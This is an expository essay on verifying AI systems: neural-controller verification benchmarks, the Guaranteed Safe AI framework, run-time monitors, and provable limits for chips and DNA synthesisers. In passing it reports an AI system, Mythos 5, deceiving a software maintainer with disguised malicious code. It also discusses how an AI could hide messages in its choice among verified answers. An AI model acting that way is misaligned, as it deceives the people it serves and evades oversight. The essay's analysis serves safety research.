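Researchers compare closed-loop tools in an annual competition called ARCH-COMP. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their tool, CLIPPER, and five others on the 12 problems from the 2025 competition. The problems include a pendulum, a cruise control system and a quadrotor drone. Each system's state consists of 2 to 12 numbers, and the neural controllers have 50 to 512 hidden units. Each problem covers 1 to 40 seconds of motion.

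At each time step, CLIPPER calculates a box that contains every state the system could have reached. The system meets its specification if no box contains an unsafe state and, when there is a goal, at least one box lies entirely within it. Because the boxes also contain states that the system can't reach, they may grow until the result is inconclusive. CLIPPER can split them into smaller boxes, but this takes time.

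Four of the 12 specifications were false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, more than any other tool. No tool could prove the specifications for the quadrotor, which has 12 state dimensions, or for a docking spacecraft, which has only 4 but the largest controller. Akinwande and colleagues had converted the problems from continuous motion to discrete steps, so the tools might do better or worse on the original versions. In 2026 the competition again had 12 problems, and four tools took part, according to *ARCH26* (2026), the workshop's list of papers.

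Other researchers can handle larger networks by proving different properties. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a system with a large network in its control loop is stable, though the bounds are cruder when computing power is limited. Having many state dimensions remains a serious obstacle. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which also splits the state space into smaller regions, reports that verification takes rapidly more computation with each added dimension and calls very large systems an open problem.

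Frontier AI models are far larger than these networks. The docking controller, which no tool could verify, has about 67,000 weights. Flan-U-PaLM, the older language model that Schuurmans connected to an external memory, has 540 billion, about eight million times as many.

Size may not be the hardest part, however, because engineers don't always have to verify the network. They can use a control envelope as a run-time monitor that checks each action before the system takes it. This is like the filter Melo and colleagues proposed, with a judge that includes a model of motion, and it works for a network of any size. Bak and Tran's method also works for a network of any size, as long as there are few enough distinct inputs to try them all, which is realistic for five rounded numbers but not for text.

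Both approaches need a model of the environment, which is difficult to build when a system uses a camera. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system whose state consists of only two numbers, the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The controller receives images, so they modeled what the camera would show with a second neural network, which generates images from the distance and four random numbers. Earlier work had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. The new experiments on this system took 120 hours of graphics processor time. Any resulting proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, which may not include anything like a foggy road.

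Extending such proofs to general AI systems would require models of far less predictable environments. Better verification tools would let engineers check larger networks. But to prove that Mythos 5 could not harm the open-source project it attacked, they would also need a mathematical model, which nobody has, of how the project's maintainer might respond to a disguised bug fix.

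## Guaranteed Safe AI: proof relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to give safety guarantees based on a mathematical model of the environment. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex and CLIPPER. The paper uses the term *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of research programmes that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

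In this approach, the verifier has to approve the AI system's outputs before they can affect the world. The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands. It doesn't have to contain the world model, which engineers can build separately.

The framework needs a world model because, without one, a verifier can check only specifications that relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as with the software for the zoo's turnstile, and not those that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. The model can be partial. For example, a model for a warehouse robot can leave out the stock market.

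Researchers could instead study the AI system until they understand its policy, and then prove properties of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world is often easier to describe than the policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. But chess is a favorable example, because its rules are the program's whole world. A care-home robot's world includes the residents, who are more complicated than the robot.

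They also doubt that testing can replace proof. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they say, it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this is too strong, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result also applies only while driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

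### The formal definition

Let *A* be the set of actions the system can take, *S* the set of states the world can be in, and *O* the set of things the system can observe. Δ(*X*) stands for the probability distributions over *X*, and P(*X*) for the sets that can be formed from members of *X*. The definition has four parts:

- A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over actions.
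- A world model *m*: *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number from 0 to 1.
- A verifier *V* calculates or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and may return a range instead of a single number.

The system is guaranteed safe if *V*(π, *m*) lies within some permissible set.

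Suppose the staircase robot crosses a landing in three moves. On each move, its world model allows any probability of slipping over the edge up to 1%. The lowest probability of a safe crossing that the model allows, ψ, is 0.99³, or about 0.970. A verifier that can't calculate this exactly might return the range 0.96 to 0.98. The robot qualifies if its builders require at least 0.95, but not if they require 0.99.

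The formal definition refers to the world model, not to the real staircase. If the robot's world model contains only flat floors, a verifier can prove that the robot never falls, and the robot will meet the definition even if it falls down the stairs. The paper's informal definition excludes this case by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. Nobody can prove that a world model meets this requirement except relative to another model, so the evidence for it has to come from observation.

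### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The examples here apply their levels to the staircase robot.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code. | The robot learned to drive in buildings where every staircase had a gate. |
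| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read. | A neural network predicts what the robot's camera will show after each possible movement. |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models of their own. | The system proposes several accounts of what a wheel does at an edge. Engineers check that it gives enough probability to the textbook account. |
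| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited. | Engineers check every rule about wheels, floors and edges, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. | A proof shows that, given the robot's weight, speed and brakes, mechanics always lets it stop within half a metre. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. | The robot must never fall, whatever the building is like. |

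A causal model describes what would happen if somebody changed something, which records of what usually happens may not show. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a predictive model that learns that poor visibility goes with more collisions. Engineers also need to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Suppose human drivers slow down so much in fog that they rarely crash at high speed. A model trained on their records might predict few serious crashes in fog, and so badly underestimate the danger for a car that doesn't slow down. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a world model is safe.

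A higher level doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. A Level 1 simulator might predict better than a Level 3 model, and expert auditors can miss what nobody has thought of, as the designers at Thule failed to account for the moon. Bak and Tran's model of flight is roughly Level 3. Anyone can read its equations, but nobody has derived its assumptions of perfect sensors and instant turns from physics.

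At Level 4, a *sound abstraction* is a simpler description that allows everything the detailed one allows, and perhaps more. Even a perfect model of physics would leave out some facts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, an engineer can't work out where a building's stairs are from the laws of mechanics.

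### Safety in every possible world

Level 5 is impossible for most requirements about outcomes because, as proved earlier, no policy is safe in every world. The robot in the table, for example, fails Level 5 because one possible world has a trapdoor under its wheels.

A proof can still cover requirements about outputs, such as a limit on the dose that a drug pump's software may command. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a guarantee about an AI agent's actions that holds whatever the underlying model outputs. The guarantee excludes hardware faults and can't cover properties that depend on what the output means, such as truthfulness.

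A proof can also establish some relations between programs. If an AI system translates a program from one language to another, a proof could show that both versions compute the same results. Yet even for this task, Dalrymple and colleagues list a world model, with assumed limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do.

Adding a condition can also make a requirement about outcomes hold in every world. For example, "if the building has no drops and nobody pushes the robot, it never falls" is automatically true in any world where the condition is false. But the condition is a world model moved into the specification. In the turnstile's notation, proving *R* from *E* and *S* together is equivalent to proving "if *E*, then *R*" from *S* alone.

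Developers can therefore reach Level 5 only by requiring less, so it is misleading to put it at the top of a safety scale. The paper also uses the level loosely, placing hand-built models of aircraft and cars at Level 4 or 5 even though a Level 5 approach by definition has no world model.

### Specifications and verifiers

The scale for specifications runs from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification covers everything people might want in every context. Avoiding collisions is a limited property that engineers can specify by hand, at about Level 3. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, partly because the world model would also have to represent the listener's life in great detail, since almost anything in it could affect whether advice does harm.

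The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three levels strong enough. At Level 8, a tester can calculate how much of the system's behaviour the tests have not covered. A Level 9 verifier proves an upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. People can rely on a proof too long to read if they trust the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long. Automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, reaches only Level 4 or 5.

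*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier can certify every system that complies with a policy. Like Rice's theorem, this result is a minor problem for Guaranteed Safe AI, which needs a proof only for the system somebody wants to use.

A more practical worry is that a capable AI system could hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 designs would all pass verification, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of information. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the verifier could require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline. Few engineering problems have exactly one answer, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

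### A self-driving car

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how their approach would apply to a self-driving car. The specification is a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, so the car might cross a painted line to avoid hitting a child. The world model is a set of driving scenarios that describe the car's parts, the road, the weather and how other road users may behave. Experts write some parts of the model and learn others from data. The AI system uses neural networks to recognise objects, predict movements and steer.

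*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that can handle a small part of such a car. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both this paper and the framework. The example is a simplified emergency braking system that has to keep the car a minimum distance from the one in front. The world model consists of a simulator and a program that generates traffic scenes.

The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees the camera, which relies on machine learning. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading, because the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them. If the radar reads 41 metres,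 the laser 39 and the camera 90, the car uses 41.

Vin and colleagues proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car by a stated amount at least 99% of the time. Both sensor guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes, so those needed no testing. The researchers spent eight hours simulating the rest. They concluded, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of only 91.55%.

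Neither figure would be acceptable on a real road, although both are lower bounds and the true rate may be much higher. The assumption about the brakes capped the combined bound at 99%, however long the researchers tested. The figures also apply only to the traffic that the program generates, and the researchers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

AI has made the proofs much faster to write. The researchers wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, whereas Claude Code wrote the proofs for a similar study of a drone in a few minutes. Checking the assumptions about sensors and brakes is harder to automate, because somebody has to test them on real equipment.

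### Monitors and backup systems

A car's guarantee holds only within its operational design domain. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want run-time monitors that trigger a backup system when the car leaves that domain, if possible before it is in danger. The car needs a backup because it can't just switch off its controller while moving. The backup has a smaller specification, such as coming to a safe stop, and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

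Ammann describes one way to decide when the backup should take over. The verifier checks only that the backup could still keep the car safe after the AI system's next move. For example, the earlier car needs about 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If the AI system makes a decision once a second and a wall is 100 metres ahead, it keeps control at first, because 70 metres would remain after one more second at this speed. Another second would leave only 40 metres, so the backup brakes when the wall is 70 metres away and stops the car with about 14 metres to spare. Repeating this check can keep the car safe for an unlimited time, as can the control envelopes that Teuber and colleagues used.

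If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 8, it needs 90 metres to stop and hits the wall. A monitor might detect the weaker braking when the driver or the AI system touches the brakes a mile earlier, and the car could then slow down. If the monitor detects it only when the wall is 70 metres away, the car can't stop in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore asks engineers to state, for each assumption, which signal they monitor, how often, what reading counts as a failure, and how quickly the system must respond.

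*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that once a monitor detects weak brakes, the car could brake earlier in future, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, but the monitor alone can't determine which it should do. Engineers also need to distinguish a car that has left its operating conditions from a model that describes those conditions wrongly. In the first case the car may only need to turn back, but in the second every car that relies on that model has the same fault.

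Engineers also have to know what to monitor. In an example from *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), a proof assumes that a certain quantity in the environment stays below 0.2, and the monitor raises an alarm when the limit rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The designers at Thule would not have built a monitor for the moon, because they hadn't realised that their system relied on any assumption about it.

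For agents based on language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

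Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to a general AI system, which people would struggle to audit. They propose that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, with no probabilities attached. The verifier must then show that the AI system is safe for every behaviour in the set. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, and it is a way to handle Knightian uncertainty.

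For the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, the set of possible responses could be just accepting the code, rejecting it or ignoring it. Since accepting malicious code would do harm, the verifier has to block the submission however careful the maintainer is. Engineers would then need no theory of how maintainers respond to disguised bug fixes. They would still need a way to prove that code is harmless, and the verifier would block every honest fix without such a proof.

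Nondeterminism can make a system extremely cautious. Suppose a pedestrian is standing one metre from a car's path, and the model allows them to step out at any moment at up to 2 metres per second, so they could be in front of the car in half a second. Assume the car reacts instantly, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and doesn't swerve or speed up. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), it needs 11.2 metres to stop and covers 6.7 metres in half a second. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 9 metres away, the car can't stop in time or get past first.

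To avoid hitting the pedestrian whenever they step out, the car's stopping distance must be no longer than the distance it covers before they reach its path:

*v*²/2*B* ≤ *vt*, which means *v* ≤ 2*Bt*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *B* is its braking rate and *t* is the time the pedestrian needs. If *t* is 0.5 seconds, the limit is 8 metres per second, or 18 miles per hour. If the model also allows the pedestrian to run at 5 metres per second, *t* falls to 0.2 seconds and the limit falls to 7 miles per hour.

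Human drivers pass pedestrians at 30 miles per hour because they expect them to stay on the pavement. Engineers can make the same assumption by removing sudden steps from the pedestrian movements that the world model allows. The car can then drive faster, but its guarantee no longer covers a pedestrian who stumbles into the road.

Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but concedes that it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out. For example, a grid operator can bound the total demand from a million homes without knowing when any one family will boil a kettle.

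Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. If the set of possible human reactions to every message includes doing something terrible, the verifier must block every message. To exclude those reactions, engineers would need the kind of psychological theory that nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How often the model is wrong

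Suppose a verifier has proved that a system is safe for *n* steps relative to a world model. Suppose also that at each step, whatever has happened before, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Then the probability that it is right at every step, and therefore that the system meets its specification in the real world, is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a simple example of including doubt about the model in the guarantee. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds and 36,000 steps take an hour.

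| ε | 1,000 steps | 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.999999 | 0.99996 |

A value of 0.37 means that the proof provides no assurance beyond 37%. The chance of an accident may be less than 63%, because many modelling errors are harmless.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the surveyor overlooked a staircase, and the model is otherwise perfect. The model then has a 0.999 chance of being right for the whole trip, because the error is either there from the start or not at all. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 0.37 for a trip of 1,000 steps.

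The paper also suggests using a system for a limited time and then verifying it again, which makes each proof easier. But ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 1,000 steps, unless somebody uses the breaks to correct the world model.

All of this requires a value for ε, which engineers might try to get by testing the model's predictions. To be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.000001, they would need about 3 million steps in a row without an error. For 0.000000001, they would need about 3 billion. The result would hold only in conditions like those tested, and Dalrymple and colleagues find the same weakness in testing AI systems directly.

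An average error rate may also not apply to the actions a capable AI system chooses. If the system searches for plans that succeed in the model, it will tend to find plans that succeed there only because the model is wrong. Attackers can also exploit such errors, and *False Prophets* (2026) reports attacks that caused text-based world models to mispredict up to 95% of the time on some categories of task. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes using live observations to estimate a model's current error and adjust the safety filter accordingly. This should help with errors that show up in the observations before they do damage.

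Human audits can also increase confidence in a world model, but they don't quantify that confidence, and AI systems may soon write models faster than people can check them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues asked five language models to write world models for nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of these had exactly the same structure as the researchers' versions. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the instructions ruled out and produced a model with 101 states.

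Some of the other differences may be harmless, since people can describe the same game in more or less detail. The researchers didn't test whether the differences led to worse plans, so their results don't supply an ε. The results show that a model can pass every consistency check and still describe a different game. A correct planner can't compensate for that, as Djaffal and colleagues write, and a correct verifier can't either.

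Proofs can at least help auditors decide where to look. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 received a faulty model of a game and a valid proof that something was impossible under the model's rules. Claude also had access to the real game and, in some runs, a list of the rules the proof used. In 12 control runs where the model contained no error, Claude raised no false alarms when it had the list, compared with an average of 0.33 per run without it. An auditor with such a list can also ignore any rule the proof doesn't use.

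Another approach, the basis of Bengio's proposal, is to learn many possible models from data and give each a probability. Engineers can also make ε smaller by making the model more cautious. For example, the assumption that the brakes achieve at least 8 metres per second squared is false on many wet roads, and lowering the figure to 4 makes it false much less often. However, this doubles the assumed stopping distance at 30 metres per second from 56 to 112 metres.

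### Whether the world is too complex to model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because developers then have to convince people that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated a stronger objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. They give three replies.

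One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Ammann adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true and sufficient even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. This answers the worry about chaotic systems well, as long as limits on the important quantities are known and leave the system something useful to do. It works less well for things the model omits entirely. Engineers at Thule could have allowed for a wide range of missile speeds and still left the moon out of their model. They could have added a general allowance for unknown causes, but deciding how large to make it is the same problem as finding ε.

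Another reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well, so an accurate world model must be possible. But a model that is good enough for planning harm may be too limited for ruling it out, because a planner needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. Planners can also correct their mistakes as they go, as Mythos 5 tried to do when a bystander exposed its malicious code. And even if an AI system has an excellent world model, the model may be in a form that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when modelling human behaviour.

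Dalrymple and colleagues' remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is correct, and the need for assumptions follows from the proof that no policy is safe in every world. Explicit assumptions are also easier for regulators and rivals to challenge. But they add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. That is true only if "world model" includes very simple assumptions, such as that a robot can't get through a locked door. If it does, the reply doesn't show that detailed models of complicated environments are feasible, or that building them is a better use of time than simple precautions such as locking doors.

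Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to list the threats that concern them and examine each one directly. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he also argues that run-time monitors would be pointless if developers had a real guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but when a guarantee depends on assumptions, developers have good reason to monitor whether those assumptions hold. For example, even if the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was perfectly safe with its doors closed, its captain needed an indicator light to show whether they were closed.

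His most serious criticism is that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI system could do. That seems plausible for infrastructure, but it leaves general assistants, the systems most people use, without a guarantee. The critics also wanted a demonstration, and ScenicProver, which appeared later that year, provides one for a simplified car. Still, world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes them among its research priorities.

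## Devices with provable limits: the DNA synthesiser

Because detailed world models are so hard to build, some researchers suggest starting with requirements that need very little world modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues mention several that they think engineers could meet fairly soon. One is that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. Another is that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, provably can't make certain pathogens.

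The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed such devices in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, including any that try to do harm. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In a 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that the harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics".

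### Programs that carry proofs

The basic component is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s. Before a computer runs the program, a small piece of software called a checker checks the proof. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI system may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy, so people need to understand only the short checker and the specification.

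The hardware runs only programs that pass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to physical actions with *provable contracts*. For instance, a drone could have a secure chip that keeps the motors off until it has checked that the flight meets certain conditions. A *meta-contract* controls changes to the conditions, for example by specifying who must vote for a change. Engineers would begin with simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, and combine them into larger devices whose proofs build on the proofs about the parts.

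Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of these programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, an AI system could write ordinary code, or researchers could extract the algorithm that a network has learned. In a small example from Tegmark's talk, a network learned to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. Addition is an easy case because everyone knows exactly what the right answer is, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a cat.

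Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it, and a powerful AI system may well find that situation. This is a good argument about a computer program, which has a finite number of possible states, all fully described. It is weaker outside the computer, where a situation that the axioms allow may not exist. Suppose the axioms describe the staircase robot but not its building. Because they allow buildings with stairs, nobody can prove from them that the robot never falls, even if it is safe because it works in a bungalow with no stairs.

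### Limits on where and when a chip runs

Several of the proposed devices restrict the chips that AI systems run on. Each also depends on something outside the rule itself.

| Device | Rule | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited chip | The program stops running after a set date. | Nobody can turn back the chip's clock. |
| Geofenced chip | The chip works only in a permitted area. | The location signals it receives are genuine. |
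| Throttled chip | The chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens. | Nobody else can issue valid tokens. |

The throttled chip's tokens can also serve as an off switch. If each token expires after an hour, a regulator can stop every chip within an hour by issuing no more. An attacker who cuts a chip's connection only makes it stop sooner, because it can't receive new tokens. If the chip instead ran until it received a command to stop, the attacker could keep it running by blocking the command.

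### Two specifications for a synthesiser

Let *r* be a request to the synthesiser, *m*(*r*) what the machine makes in response (possibly nothing), and *L* a list of forbidden sequences. One possible specification is:

*For every request* r, m(r) *is not on the list* L.

A more ambitious one uses *W*, the set of worlds that the machine might be in:

*For every request* r *and every world* w *in* W, m(r) *harms nobody in* w.

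The list specification is easy to meet. The machine's software compares each request with *L* before it starts, and stops if there is a match. This is the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, with a list serving as the judge. An engineer can prove that the software works without knowing any biology or why any sequence is on the list. The proof would be just as valid for a list of random letters, and every synthesiser would meet the specification if the list were empty.

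The list specification is not quite an input-output specification, because *m*(*r*) is a physical substance and the software controls only the commands to the machine. The proof therefore needs a small world model, in which the machine makes what the software commands and only the software can command it. These are facts about one machine, which its makers can take apart and test.

Proving the harm specification would require a model of what each possible product does in the human body, as well as knowledge of who might be exposed to it and what people would do with it. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes ask for this much. Discussing how terrorists might use AI to create a virus, they write that an AI system for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and that synthesisers would not operate without "a proof of safety". For automated medical research,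 Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an intermediate specification, a limit on how strongly a molecule can cause disease, but this also requires a model of the body.

The list specification is provable because it leaves all of this out. The machine will make any dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and the proof will still be valid. That includes sequences that nobody yet knows are dangerous, like the protein interaction in the pharmaceutical company example. The machine will also refuse to make a listed sequence for a laboratory that needs it to develop a vaccine. Biologists can add to the list, but a longer list blocks more legitimate work.

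Engineers could reverse the rule and allow only approved sequences. This would block unknown dangers by default, but it would also block much of biology, which consists of making things that nobody has made before. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds challenges readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on making DNA synthesis secure.

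A provable list would still be useful, because biosecurity experts could stop worrying about bugs in the software that enforces it and spend their time deciding what belongs on it. A meta-contract could ensure that only the right people can change the list.

### Why perfect physics would not settle toxicity

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not determine toxicity, which also depends on *initial conditions*, here the state of human cells. The harm specification therefore could not be proved from the laws of physics alone, the most ambitious kind of world model they consider. They believe that current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, so a proof based on those theories should be reliable there, but it would still need information about the cells.

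They propose to infer the missing facts from data and allow cautiously for uncertainty. This is sensible, but the conclusion then depends on the quality of the data, as in ordinary toxicology. If the proof assumed something false about liver cells, for example, it could be valid and its conclusion still wrong.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro answers that the known laws agree with every experiment at energies below about 100 billion electronvolts, some ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond. If so, new physics is unlikely to matter to a synthesiser, and Goertzel's objection is weak. The objection in the footnote remains, because it would apply even if the known laws were complete.

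### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson criticised both papers in 2024, arguing mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and that engineers have no complete set of rules for the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

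Dickson then argues that to prove a sequence is harmless, researchers would have to predict precisely how a new virus would affect somebody, which would mean simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made up of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from data about a real body. In 2024, Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

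Toxicologists estimate risk from experiments rather than by simulating whole bodies. Dickson doesn't object to estimates, but points out that an estimated 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee of never making one.

He also expects AI to help with proofs long before it helps much with models and data, which human experts have already worked on for decades. Some evidence from 2026 fits this. Claude Code wrote the proofs for a drone in minutes, while the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested on nine simple games rarely reproduced the games' intended structure. But results from nine games are weak evidence of what AI will do for biology.

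One defender of the proposals replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had asked only for synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. That is a fair defence of the list specification, but not of Tegmark and Omohundro's demand for a proof that a design is safe for humans. Dickson's argument against that demand seems to me decisive for now.

### Hatfield-Dodds's three arguments

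In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one part of safety research, but he gives three arguments that many papers claim too much for it.

His first is that neural networks are far too large for current verification tools, even at a few billion parameters. A proof that treats a network's rounded numbers as exact also wouldn't apply to the real network. Omohundro replied to a similar point under the 2024 post that a verifier can calculate with intervals that are certain to contain the true values. These intervals can become too wide to be useful. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the simplest method gives a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, although it is always 0. Better methods avoid this mistake, but Omohundro accepts that bounding the behaviour of a large network may not be fruitful. He would instead require the network to produce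 a simpler program with a proof, and wouldn't let it act in dangerous settings if it couldn't.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This is a serious problem for a plan to replace general AI systems with verified programs, but not for the synthesiser, which doesn't need a neural network to compare a request with a list.

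His second argument is that much of reality is unknown. He says that Tegmark and Omohundro's synthesiser would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't even know what all the DNA in the human body is. This objection, like Dickson's, applies to the harm specification.

The third argument is about using AI only to build verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds supports such tools but thinks they can't replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because somebody will turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it express the answer as commands for a robot, and running it in a loop.

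### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro says that critics have the claim backwards. He and Tegmark say that if a system guarantees a property, there is a proof of it, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits. They don't say that formal methods can guarantee any safety property somebody might want. Their claim is more modest than the paper's language about proofs of safety for humans, and easier to defend, but it leaves open how many important properties any useful system can guarantee.

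He answers the complaint that most software is impossible to verify by arguing, much as Melo and colleagues did, that engineers can design systems to be verifiable.

He also points out that a proof about a physical system doesn't always need a simulation. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, without friction. Let *x* be its distance from the resting point and *v* its speed. Its total energy stays constant:

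½*mv*² + ½*kx*² = *E*

The first term is never negative, so ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight will always stay within 10 centimetres of the resting point. The proof doesn't require calculating the weight's position at any particular time, which answers the claim that only a full simulation could prove anything about a body. But to prove a DNA sequence harmless in this way, biologists would need a simple quantity that limits all the damage the sequence could do, and nobody has found one.

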